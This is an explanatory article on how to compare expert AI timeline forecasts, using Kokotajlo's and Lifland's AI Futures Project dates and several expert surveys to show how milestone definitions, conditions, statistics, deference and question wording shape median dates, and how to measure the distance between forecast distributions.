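# Comparing expert AI timelines: what a gap between median dates does and does not show

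## What a median date is, and what it leaves out

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, or milestone. Forecasters usually give a single date, the median, by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave mid-2028 as his date for the Automated Coder, roughly an AI that can do all of a leading AI company's programming. His colleague Eli Lifland gave mid-2030. Both dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The two men used the same quantitative model, but each entered his own estimates.

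The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. Kokotajlo founded it after leaving OpenAI in mid-2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes his work at OpenAI as governance research on scenario planning. The same page ranks Lifland first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting programme. The group became widely known through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which an American company has a superhuman programmer by the spring of 2027.

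The two forecasters are useful to compare because they have so much in common. They use the same definitions and the same model, share an office culture of argument and revision, and publish the full range of dates they consider possible, yet they named dates two years apart.

### From a curve to a date

Behind each date is a probability distribution. The forecaster takes one milestone and states, for every future date, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. Drawn as a graph, this gives a line that climbs from left to right and never falls, since a milestone that has arrived stays arrived. The steeper the line in a given year, the more probability the forecaster puts on that year. An invented forecast shows the arithmetic:

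| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2040 | 30% | 85% |
| 2041–2060 | 7% | 92% |
| After 2060, or never | 8% | |

The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. If F(t) is the probability of arrival by date t, the median is the date at which F(t) = 0.5. In the table, the running total reaches 50% halfway through 2030.

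The modal year is the year the forecaster thinks most likely. In the table, that is 2028, with 20%; no other year has more than 15%.

The 80% interval runs from the date by which the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving to the date by which it has a 90% chance. That leaves a 10% chance that the milestone comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later or never. The invented forecaster's interval runs from the end of 2027 to around 2055.

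A forecaster with this table can consistently say that 2028 is the most likely year and that the milestone will probably not have arrived by the end of 2028, because 70% of the probability lies beyond that year. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was originally Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), when work on the first draft began in January 2024. By the time the scenario came out, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but the authors still thought 2027 was the most likely year. Several newspapers later missed this distinction between the median and the most likely year.

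Forecasters have a good reason to prefer the median to an ordinary average. A forecaster who gives any probability to "never" has no finite average date, but still has a median date if that probability is below one half. The median also doesn't change if the last 8% in the table moves from 2070 to 2700. This stability is convenient, but a reader who has only the median can't tell how far the forecast's other dates spread on either side of it.

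### Kokotajlo's forecast of January 2026

A real curve looks much like the invented one. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's distribution for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaks in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would exist by then. His median was December 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

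The forecast with a median of 2030 gives about 28% to the American presidential term that ends in January 2029, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. Someone told only "2030" would probably picture that year and perhaps one on either side. A government that prepared for 2030 alone would leave out more than a quarter of the probability at the near end and about as much at the far end.

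The dates in the January curve are now out of date. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. The January curve is still instructive for its lopsided shape, which nearly all forecasts of this kind have.

### Why the late dates stretch so far

Statisticians call such a curve right-skewed, or say it has a long right tail. It has this shape partly because a milestone that has not arrived yet cannot arrive before today, but there is no limit on how late it may come.

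The width of a forecast's date range also depends on how fast the forecaster expects progress to be. Suppose a milestone needs between four and eight more doublings of some measure of AI ability. If each doubling takes four months, the milestone arrives after 16 to 32 months, a window of 16 months. If each takes a year, it arrives after four to eight years, a window of four years. The forecaster is equally unsure in both cases about how much progress the milestone requires, but the slower pace makes the window three times as wide.

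Progress may well slow if the milestone does not come early. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced the model that Kokotajlo and Lifland share, lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as limits that AI companies could reach. In reply to a reader's question about the model, the AI Futures Project explained that a forecaster may therefore become less certain of the date after a year of new evidence, although new evidence should normally make a forecaster more certain. This can happen if the evidence points to a later arrival, because the probability moves into the years where growth is slower and the curve is wider.

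Doubts about the model can lengthen the tail further. In December 2025 the model, run with Lifland's inputs, gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by 2062. Lifland thought that the model might contain undiscovered mistakes, and that a shortage of training data might slow progress in ways it did not represent. His own median was mid-2032, with a 10% date five years earlier, in mid-2027, and a 90% date more than fifty years later, in 2085.

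Kokotajlo responded to his doubts differently. He left his median where the model had put it and widened the forecast on both sides, to something like a 9% chance of drastic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. Anyone who followed only his median would have seen no adjustment at all. (The 6% does not quite fit the TED-AI curve of the following month, which leaves at least 10% for the years after 2050. He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant something looser by "AGI", a word the group uses for a whole bundle of milestones.)

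Two people's tails can also differ far more than their medians do. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave new dates for the Automated Coder, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's 10% date was January 2027 and Lifland's was June 2027, five months apart. Their medians were November 2027 and January 2030, 26 months apart, and their 90% dates were April 2030 and October 2070, more than 40 years apart. The gap between their medians doesn't show that they nearly agreed on how soon the Automated Coder might come but disagreed widely on how late.

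### The milestones

A median date means little unless the milestone is specified. Three milestones matter most in these forecasts, and the AI Futures Project expects them to occur in the order below.

An **Automated Coder (AC)** is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model uses a stricter definition, under which the AI, if placed in a present-day company, would have to be as productive on its own as the company's human coders working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. The everyday definition depends on a choice that no company is likely to face, and a company could have such an AI and still keep all its engineers. A LessWrong commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reasonably asked how anyone would know that the milestone had been reached.

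**Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** AI research requires coding and what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which is skill at choosing a direction, picking experiments and understanding the results. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. In the model, a SAR must qualify as an Automated Coder and match the research taste of a staff whose members are all as good as the company's top researcher.

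The **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** milestone extends beyond AI research to virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, an AI reaches it if, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. The group warns that its translation from skill at AI research to general ability is very rough, so a TED-AI date involves extra guesswork that an AC date does not.

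Forecasters date these milestones by projecting simpler measurements forward. One such measurement is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, where length is how long a skilled human would need. The research organisation METR publishes time horizons for coding tasks, and the AI Futures Project's model originally relied on them to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive.

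Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so 2x means twice as fast. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought uplift was a much better guide than time horizons but lacked the data to use it. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had made it their preferred method, partly because it is easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon it would need.

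### What the two years might consist of

A reader of the April update asked what accounted for the difference between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates, whether there were a few key disagreements, and how large they were. People who name different dates sometimes expect different things to happen, but a gap of one or two years can also come from wording, rounding or judgement.

Even one person's median dates can differ because they refer to different milestones. In April 2025 Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder, an earlier concept similar to the Automated Coder but more demanding, and 2031 for TED-AI. If one newspaper had quoted the first date as his forecast for "advanced AI" and another had quoted the second, their reports would have differed by a year. The newsletter writer thezvi made the general point that "different people are talking about different things" when discussing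 forecasts from late 2026 in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

Rounding to whole years can distort a small gap between forecasts. If one forecaster says 2030 and another says 2031, the dates they mean may be a day apart, at the turn of the year, or almost two years apart. When the AI Futures Project charted the history of its members' views, it counted a bare year as the middle of that year unless it had a more exact record. It had one for Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast, in which "2030" meant December 2030. The mid-year rule would have placed his date about five months too early.

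Judgement is harder to separate from disagreement about the world. In December 2025 Lifland added about a year and a half to the model's median for his inputs, and Kokotajlo added nothing to his. They differed over how far to trust a model they had built together, and no measurement of AI progress that month could have settled it. Such judgements can also be unstable. One forecaster who commented on the April update placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked more closely at his numbers and said he was close to Lifland on both AC and TED-AI, and that his views were not very stable on reflection.

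A gap of one or two years can reflect a disagreement about the world, but it can also come from wording, rounding or judgement. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same milestone and the same model, and they gave their dates to the nearest half-year. That rules out the most basic misunderstandings, but it does not show how much of the remaining two-year gap comes from different expectations about AI and how much from different habits in turning the same evidence into a date.

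## Checking that two forecasts answer the same question

Unlike Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates, most forecasts that people compare come from different organisations, which asked different people different things. The gap between two dates can count as a disagreement only if the forecasts share the same milestone, condition, statistic, kind of belief and form of question. A mismatch in any one of these can produce a gap as large as the two years between Kokotajlo and Lifland, and a small change in the wording of a milestone has coincided with a gap of a century.

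### The same milestone

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked some participants when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). It told both groups to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

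Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The date for occupations should then be no later than the date for tasks, or at least close to it. In the respondents' combined forecasts, machines had a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047, but didn't reach a 50% chance of doing every occupation until 2116, 69 years later. The 10% dates were only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037.

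The pattern was already present in the 2016 edition, for which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives waits of 45 and 122 years. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the dates from the newest edition in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Year of survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
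| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts collected its newest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so the often-quoted 2047 is out of date and its replacement was already more than 18 months old when it appeared. Only about 10% of the 19,874 invitations received a reply. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* counts only the respondents who remained after the project removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts found people to invite.

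Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they offer several possibilities. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Working through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may have thought of occupations as including physical work and of tasks as excluding it, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. The instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption also appeared only in the question about tasks.

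A writer can take either 2047 or 2116 from this one survey and call it the year when AI researchers expect machines to do all human work. Definitions also change when other writers repeat the numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns about the 69-year gap but describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a much lower bar than the survey's definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A reader of the review would take 2047 as the forecast for an easier milestone than the one the respondents dated.

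"AGI" is even harder to pin down, because each organisation uses its own definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers that the institute's monthly panel gave in April and May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. To count as AGI in the panel's question, a system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

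This definition is demanding because a single occupation that doesn't meet it is enough to delay the date. A footnote to the same post defines the milestone differently, as a commercial system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version requires higher performance but allows more exceptions, so it is the wrong milestone to quote beside the panel's date.

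The panel's question includes a written definition of AGI, but AGI counts as having arrived only when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. A system could meet the written criteria a year or two before most of the panel accepted that it had. AI Impacts instead set its milestone at the point where the technology becomes feasible, even if no one sells or uses it.

### The same condition

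A conditional forecast applies only if its condition is met, and people can easily leave out the condition when they repeat the date. Forecasters can lose track of it too. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not been clear about whether its dates were for the actual world or for a world in which AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but the forecasters had not thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed no such slowdown.

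The group decided to assume full-speed AI development in all its later forecasts and edited the materials to match. It considers such a forecast more informative than one that tries to account for the likelihood of various degrees of slowdown. This is reasonable for a group that writes about policy, because a government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know what would happen if it did nothing. But someone deciding whether to start a seven-year medical degree would probably prefer a date that takes possible slowdowns into account.

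In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a milestone arrives by the end of 2029 if development goes at full speed, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out arrival by then. The chance of arrival by the end of 2029 in the actual world is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, so the forecaster's median for the actual world is 2030 or later. How much later depends on the rest of the probability curve. Two people could therefore agree on every technical question and still name different years because only one of them took politics into account.

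The AI Futures Project did not say which of its members had assumed what, so differing assumptions could explain part of the two-year gap of April 2026. They could also explain part of any change between either man's April date and his August one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median dates are easy to misread because they assume that the forecast event happens, a condition the institute stated. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute then asked in what year this would happen if it happened at all. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

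The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees or agrees only after 2100. To put it back, multiply the two probabilities:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, given before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The panel's answers therefore imply an unconditional chance of about 40% by 2050, so the unconditional median is later. It falls where the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the panel's 50% point in 2050 and its 75% point in 2065, so linear interpolation gives an unconditional median of about 2057 or 2058.

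These figures are rough, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians across a panel and need not belong to the same person. Each panelist has an overall chance of AGI by 2050, which is the product of his or her own two answers, and the median of those products can differ from the product of the medians. Two invented panels of three people, A, B and C, show by how much:

| | A | B | C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
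| Both panels: chance of AGI before 2100 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Panel 1: chance by 2050 if before 2100 | 50% | 20% | 90% | 50% |
| Panel 1: overall chance by 2050 | 47.5% | 16% | 45% | 45% |
| Panel 2: chance by 2050 if before 2100 | 20% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Panel 2: overall chance by 2050 | 19% | 72% | 25% | 25% |

Both panels would publish the same two medians, 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. The median panelist's overall chance is 45% on one panel and 25% on the other. Such differences would be small if the experts nearly agreed, but Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Calculating the median panelist's overall chance exactly requires the individual answers.

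With the condition removed, the panel's forecasts can be loosely compared with older ones. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the same institute asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Experts gave a 45.5% chance that he would by 2050, and superforecasters gave 20.5%. In 2026, both groups gave roughly 40%. The superforecasters' estimate about doubled, which is a large enough change to suggest a real shift. The experts' slight drop is too small to suggest one, since at most 15 of them answered in 2022 and the question now depends on the majority of a panel instead of Bostrom's opinion.

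### The same statistic

Two summaries of the same answers can be decades apart. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, which asked experts by what year they saw a 50% probability of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because very late answers pull up a mean but not a median. A milder case came after *AI 2027* was published, when the most likely year was confused with the median.

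A group's date also depends on how the members' answers are combined. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is the middle value of the panelists' dates. AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's three answers, averages the curves, and takes the date at which the average reaches 50%. That date can differ from the middle researcher's date, although people often call it the researchers' median. Suppose five people put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 90%, 60%, 50%, 10% and 5%. The middle person's median date is 2040, but the average of the five probabilities is 43%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% after 2040.

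Data processing alone can move a forecast date by a year. AI Impacts originally gave 2059 as its 2022 survey's result for when AI could do every task. Grace and colleagues give 2060 from the same responses, after small changes to the code and data cleaning. The composition of the group can move the date much further. In the 2016 survey, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Asian respondents expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and North Americans in 74, so a different mix of respondents from the two regions would have produced a different date.

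Readers can also create mismatches by adding medians together. Suppose a forecaster's median is two years for the time until the Automated Coder, and one year for the time from then to TED-AI. The forecaster's median for the total time to TED-AI is not necessarily three years, because the median of a sum generally differs from the sum of the medians.

Suppose two independent waits have medians of two years and one year, and each follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the natural logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. If that bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, each wait has about a two-thirds chance of lasting between 0.37 and 2.7 times its median. For the wait with the two-year median, that is roughly nine months to five and a half years.

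The median of the total is about 3.6 years, by numerical integration, and the chance that both waits are over within three years is only about 41%. This is because both waits have long right tails. The longer wait can fall at most two years below its median and the shorter at most one, but either can run five or ten years above. Unlike the medians, the means do add, at about 3.3 and 1.6 years for the two waits and about 4.9 for the total.

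The size of the error depends on how closely the two waits are correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, the median total would be exactly three years. For real AI forecasts, the median in this example would probably be between three and 3.6 years, because much of what would bring the Automated Coder early, such as plentiful computing power, would also speed up the research that follows. A model that simulates both stages accounts for this correlation, but a reader can't work it out from two published medians, so the forecaster's own date for the later milestone is a better source.

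Subtracting one median from another fails for the same reason. If a person's median date for TED-AI is 18 months after his median date for the Automated Coder, 18 months need not be his most likely or median estimate of the time between them.

### The same kind of belief

A forecast date may be a model's output, its author's estimate after considering the model's faults, or the author's estimate after also considering other people's opinions. These can differ by years, and readers usually can't tell from the date alone which one it is.

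The Direct Approach, a model from the research organisation Epoch, uses scaling laws (regularities in how AI performance improves with computing power) to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would require. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that, with Epoch's default inputs, the model gives a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. The defaults extrapolate historical trends and do not represent the all-things-considered view of Epoch's staff. It would therefore be wrong to say that Epoch expects transformative AI in 2036, or to treat a gap between that date and another forecaster's considered opinion as a disagreement to be explained. Lifland's own dates have likewise differed from what the AI Futures model gave for his inputs.

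Deference is less visible. A forecaster defers when they move their estimate towards someone else's because they trust that person's judgement, not because a particular argument persuaded them. This is often sensible, because if a colleague with a good record and similar evidence names a much later date, she may well have noticed something the forecaster missed.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, regularly states his view mostly before deference, meaning that his number mainly reflects his own reading of the evidence, before any large adjustment towards what other informed people think. The word "mostly" is needed because nobody who works in a small field and talks to colleagues every week can remove their influence completely. The date he gives this way may not be the one he would bet on, but it lets other people combine his own assessment with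 theirs.

Deference can hide a disagreement when forecasters don't say whether they have adjusted their dates toward other people's. If two forecasters' own analyses point to 2028 and 2032, and each moves halfway toward the other out of respect, both will say 2030. A reader would conclude that they agree, although neither has changed his mind about how AI works. Anyone who then averaged opinions across the field would count each analysis twice, once in its author's date and once in the colleague's.

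Something like this happened within the AI Futures Project in August 2026, when Kokotajlo was estimating how fast coding uplift was growing, measured as the amount by which it exceeds 1x. He read surveys of Anthropic's employees as suggesting that this amount was doubling about every three and a half months. But he entered a median of five months, partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that growth was slower.

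We can estimate the adjustment's effect with the group's simplest extrapolation. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2x in August and thought that 20x would correspond to the Automated Coder. The excess over 1x therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. That is about 15 months if each doubling takes three and a half months, and about 21 if each takes five. By this calculation, deference made Kokotajlo's date about six months later and moved it towards that of the colleague with whom readers most often compare him. His full forecast also drew on other methods, so the effect on his final median was probably smaller.

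### The same form of question

People give different dates for the same milestone depending on what they have to fill in. AI Impacts has tested this in each of its surveys by using two forms of question. In the fixed-years form, respondents get a set of future dates and supply probabilities. In the fixed-probabilities form, they get a set of probabilities, usually 10%, 50% and 90%, and supply the number of years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from 2019, gives wording of both types. Half of its question reads, "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years? 20 years? 50 years?" The other half begins, "How many years from now will HLMI exist with 10% probability?" (HLMI is high-level machine intelligence.)

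In the 2023 survey, the 50% date depended on the form of the question, although both forms seem to measure the same probability curve. The date was 34 years away with the fixed-years form and 17 years away with the fixed-probabilities form. AI Impacts gave the two forms equal weight to get its published date of 2047. With the same population and the same definition, it would have reported roughly 2057 if it had used only the fixed-years form, or roughly 2040 if it had used only the fixed-probabilities form.

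Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, but earlier surveys also produced later dates when respondents gave probabilities for fixed years. Someone answering with years states a 50% date directly, but if someone says 20% within ten years, 35% within twenty and 60% within fifty, the date depends on the curve that the researchers draw between the last two points. This alone may not account for a factor of two. People may also be more comfortable giving a low number when asked for the probability "within ten years".

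A forecaster who publishes a whole distribution has usually had the chance to compare the probability it gives for a particular year with the year it gives for a particular probability, and to notice if the answers conflict. Most survey respondents have not had that chance. A ten-year gap between a survey and an individual forecaster is therefore weaker evidence of disagreement than the same gap between two people who each produced a whole distribution.

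Some survey questions ask respondents to predict other people's judgments instead of giving their own probability for an event. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match when 2030 came. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. After critics pointed out the difference, it changed the report to say, for example, that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose one of the scenarios.

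The share of panelists expected to choose a scenario can be very different from the probability that most of them will choose it. A panelist might be almost certain that 77% of her colleagues will pick moderate progress and 23% rapid progress. She would then answer 23% for rapid progress, even though she sees almost no chance that most of the panel will choose it. The institute avoids this problem in its AGI question by asking for the probability that a majority will agree. But panelists must still predict what their colleagues will say, so someone who thought the panel slow to accept new developments would name a later date than she would for AGI itself.

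### A checklist

The table applies the checks to two forecasts from the first half of 2026 that seem to be twenty years apart: Kokotajlo's January median of December 2030 for TED-AI and the expert panel's 2050 for AGI.

| Check | Kokotajlo, December 2030 | Expert panel, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| **Milestone:** what has to exist, and who decides? | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, whether or not it is on sale | A commercial system within a cost limit, once most of the panel agrees that it qualifies |
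| **Condition:** what does the date assume? | Unclear until August whether the group's dates allowed for slowdowns | That the panel agrees before 2100 |
| **Statistic:** what does the date summarise? | One person's median | The median of many people's conditional medians |
| **Kind of belief:** model, own view, or view after deference? | His own view, with the median left where the model put it | Predictions of what fellow panelists will accept |
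| **Form of question:** what did the forecaster fill in? | A probability for every year | A probability, then a year on the assumption that it happens |

The two forecasts differ on every line, so the twenty-year gap between their median dates cannot be the size of their disagreement. They almost certainly do disagree, though. Removing the panel's condition widens the gap by moving the panel's date into the late 2050s, and a delay of a few years before the panel recognised AGI would close only a small part of it.

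## Measuring how far apart two forecasts are

If two forecasts answer the same question, we can subtract one median date from the other. The difference is in years, which is an awkward unit for a disagreement about probabilities. Two forecasters whose medians are two years apart might make nearly the same bets, or they might take opposite sides of almost any bet on the subject.

### Turning years into percentage points

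Take the invented forecaster with a median in mid-2030, who gave a 45% chance of arrival by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030. Suppose a colleague has the same curve moved one year later. Her chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is then 45%, the same as his by the end of 2029. Their medians are a year apart, and their chances of arrival by the end of 2030 differ by ten points, which is the probability he puts on arrival during 2030.

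The same reasoning works for any small gap. If g is the gap between the medians in years, and f is the probability that the forecasters put on each year around that time, then at a date near the medians

difference in probability ≈ g × f

At 10% a year, a one-year gap is worth about ten points and a six-month gap about five.

Kokotajlo's January 2026 curve for TED-AI, which the philosopher Toby Ord analyses in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, gives a realistic value for f of about nine percentage points a year, since it puts 35% on the four-year presidential term that begins in January 2029. If someone else had the same curve moved two years later, their forecast would be roughly 18 points lower at the date where Kokotajlo's reaches 50%, or about 32%. This is a real disagreement, but a 32% chance of rain and a 50% chance are both high enough to justify taking an umbrella.

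Conversely, dividing a change in probability by f gives the change in the median, so when a forecaster's curve is flat, a small change in probability can move the median a long way. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and by early 2020 he had raised it to 40%. The AI Futures Project had no record of his medians from those years, so it guessed from these probabilities that his median had moved from about 2070 to about 2050, a shift of twenty years for ten percentage points. On his January 2026 curve, the same ten points would have moved the median by about 13 months.

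The relation is an approximation that assumes the two curves have nearly the same shape and f stays roughly level across the gap. If a forecaster put 50% on a single year and a colleague's median was three years later, the formula would give a difference of 150 percentage points, which is impossible.

### Comparing whole curves

Total variation distance has neither of these limits. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any one event, such as arrival by a certain date, after it, or within some span of years. The distance is 0 if the forecasts are identical and 1 if they have no overlap.

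The largest difference can be found without checking every possible event. *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (Reddad, 2018) gives an equivalent definition, which is half the sum of the differences between the two curves, ignoring their signs. Two invented forecasts show why this works.

| Period | Forecast A | Forecast B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
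| 2027–2028 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| 2029–2030 | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| After 2030, or never | 30% | 50% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, and half of that is 20, a distance of 0.2. Halving the sum corrects for double counting: each forecast adds up to 100%, so any extra probability B gives to arrival after 2030 or never must be missing from its earlier years, and the sum includes both differences. That late or never outcome is also the event on which the forecasts differ most, at 30% and 50%.

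The distance also determines how well someone could guess which forecast a date came from. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two forecasts, draws an arrival date at random from it, and shows the date to a player who knows both forecasts. A player using the best strategy picks the right forecast with probability (1 + distance) / 2. At a distance of 0.2, that is 60%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from a blind guess. So even if one of two such forecasts were exactly right, the milestone's arrival date would be weak evidence about which one.

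### A formula for lognormal forecasts

For an invented pair of forecasts with convenient shapes, the distance takes one line to calculate. Let each forecaster's wait until the milestone be lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve). The formula needs these quantities:

- m₁ and m₂ are the two median waits in years, counted from today, and m₂ is the longer one.
- s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait, which measures the width of the forecast. Both forecasters have the same s.
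- ln is the natural logarithm.
- Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below x.

Then

d = ln(m₂ / m₁) / s

total variation distance = 2Φ(d/2) − 1

Here d is the number of standard deviations between the centres of the two bell curves. The curves have the same width, so they cross once, at the midpoint between their centres. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) also uses this step to bound the distance between bell curves. The earlier forecaster puts more probability on every date before the crossing and less on every date after it, so the two forecasters differ most on the probability of arrival before the crossing. The earlier forecaster gives this a probability of Φ(d/2) and the later one gives it 1 − Φ(d/2). Subtracting the second from the first gives the formula. In calendar time, the crossing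 comes at the square root of m₁ × m₂.

The lognormal is a simplification. It assigns no probability to "never", and it makes the forecast equally wide on both sides of the median when measured in ratios. If the median date is three times as far away as the 10% date, the 90% date is three times as far away as the median. Real forecasts don't always have this symmetry. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 10%, 50% and 90% dates for the Automated Coder were about 5, 15 and 44 months away, which fits a lognormal with s of about 0.85 almost perfectly. Lifland's were about 10, 41 and 530 months away. His median was about four times as far away as his 10% date, but his 90% date was about thirteen times as far away as his median, so no single value of s fits his forecast.

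### Three gaps of two years

The pairs below are invented, and in each of them the medians are two years apart.

| Median waits | s | Date where the curves cross | Earlier forecaster's chance by then | Later forecaster's chance by then | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 years | 1 | 4.9 years | 58% | 42% | 0.16 |
| 4 and 6 years | 0.2 | 4.9 years | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 and 2.5 years | 1 | 1.1 years | 79% | 21% | 0.58 |

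With waits of four and six years and s = 1, the ratio of the waits is 1.5 and its logarithm is 0.405, so d is also 0.405. Φ(0.203) is 0.58, so the distance is 0.16. Both forecasts are wide. The earlier forecaster gives about a two-thirds chance that the wait will last between 18 months and 11 years, and most of that range is also plausible to the later forecaster. The simple relation gives the same distance here, because both forecasters assign a probability of about 8% a year around the crossing, and multiplying that by the two-year gap gives 16%.

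Reducing s to 0.2 changes only the forecasters' confidence. The earlier forecaster now gives a two-thirds chance that the wait lasts between 3.3 and 4.9 years, and the later one gives the same chance to a wait of 4.9 to 7.3 years. These ranges barely touch, so the two disagree strongly about how AI is developing, and at least one of them is badly overconfident.

The pair with waits of six months and two and a half years has the same s as the first pair, but the milestone is much closer. The earlier forecaster gives a 76% chance of arrival within a year and the later one gives 18%, compared with 8% and 4% in the first pair. The formula depends on the ratio of the waits, and two years is half of a four-year wait but four times a six-month wait.

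A two-year gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how wide the forecasts are and how near the milestone is. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for the automation of remote work. Next to those differences, a two-year gap would have been hard to notice. Ord points out that even these three forecasts overlap a great deal, because all of them are broad.

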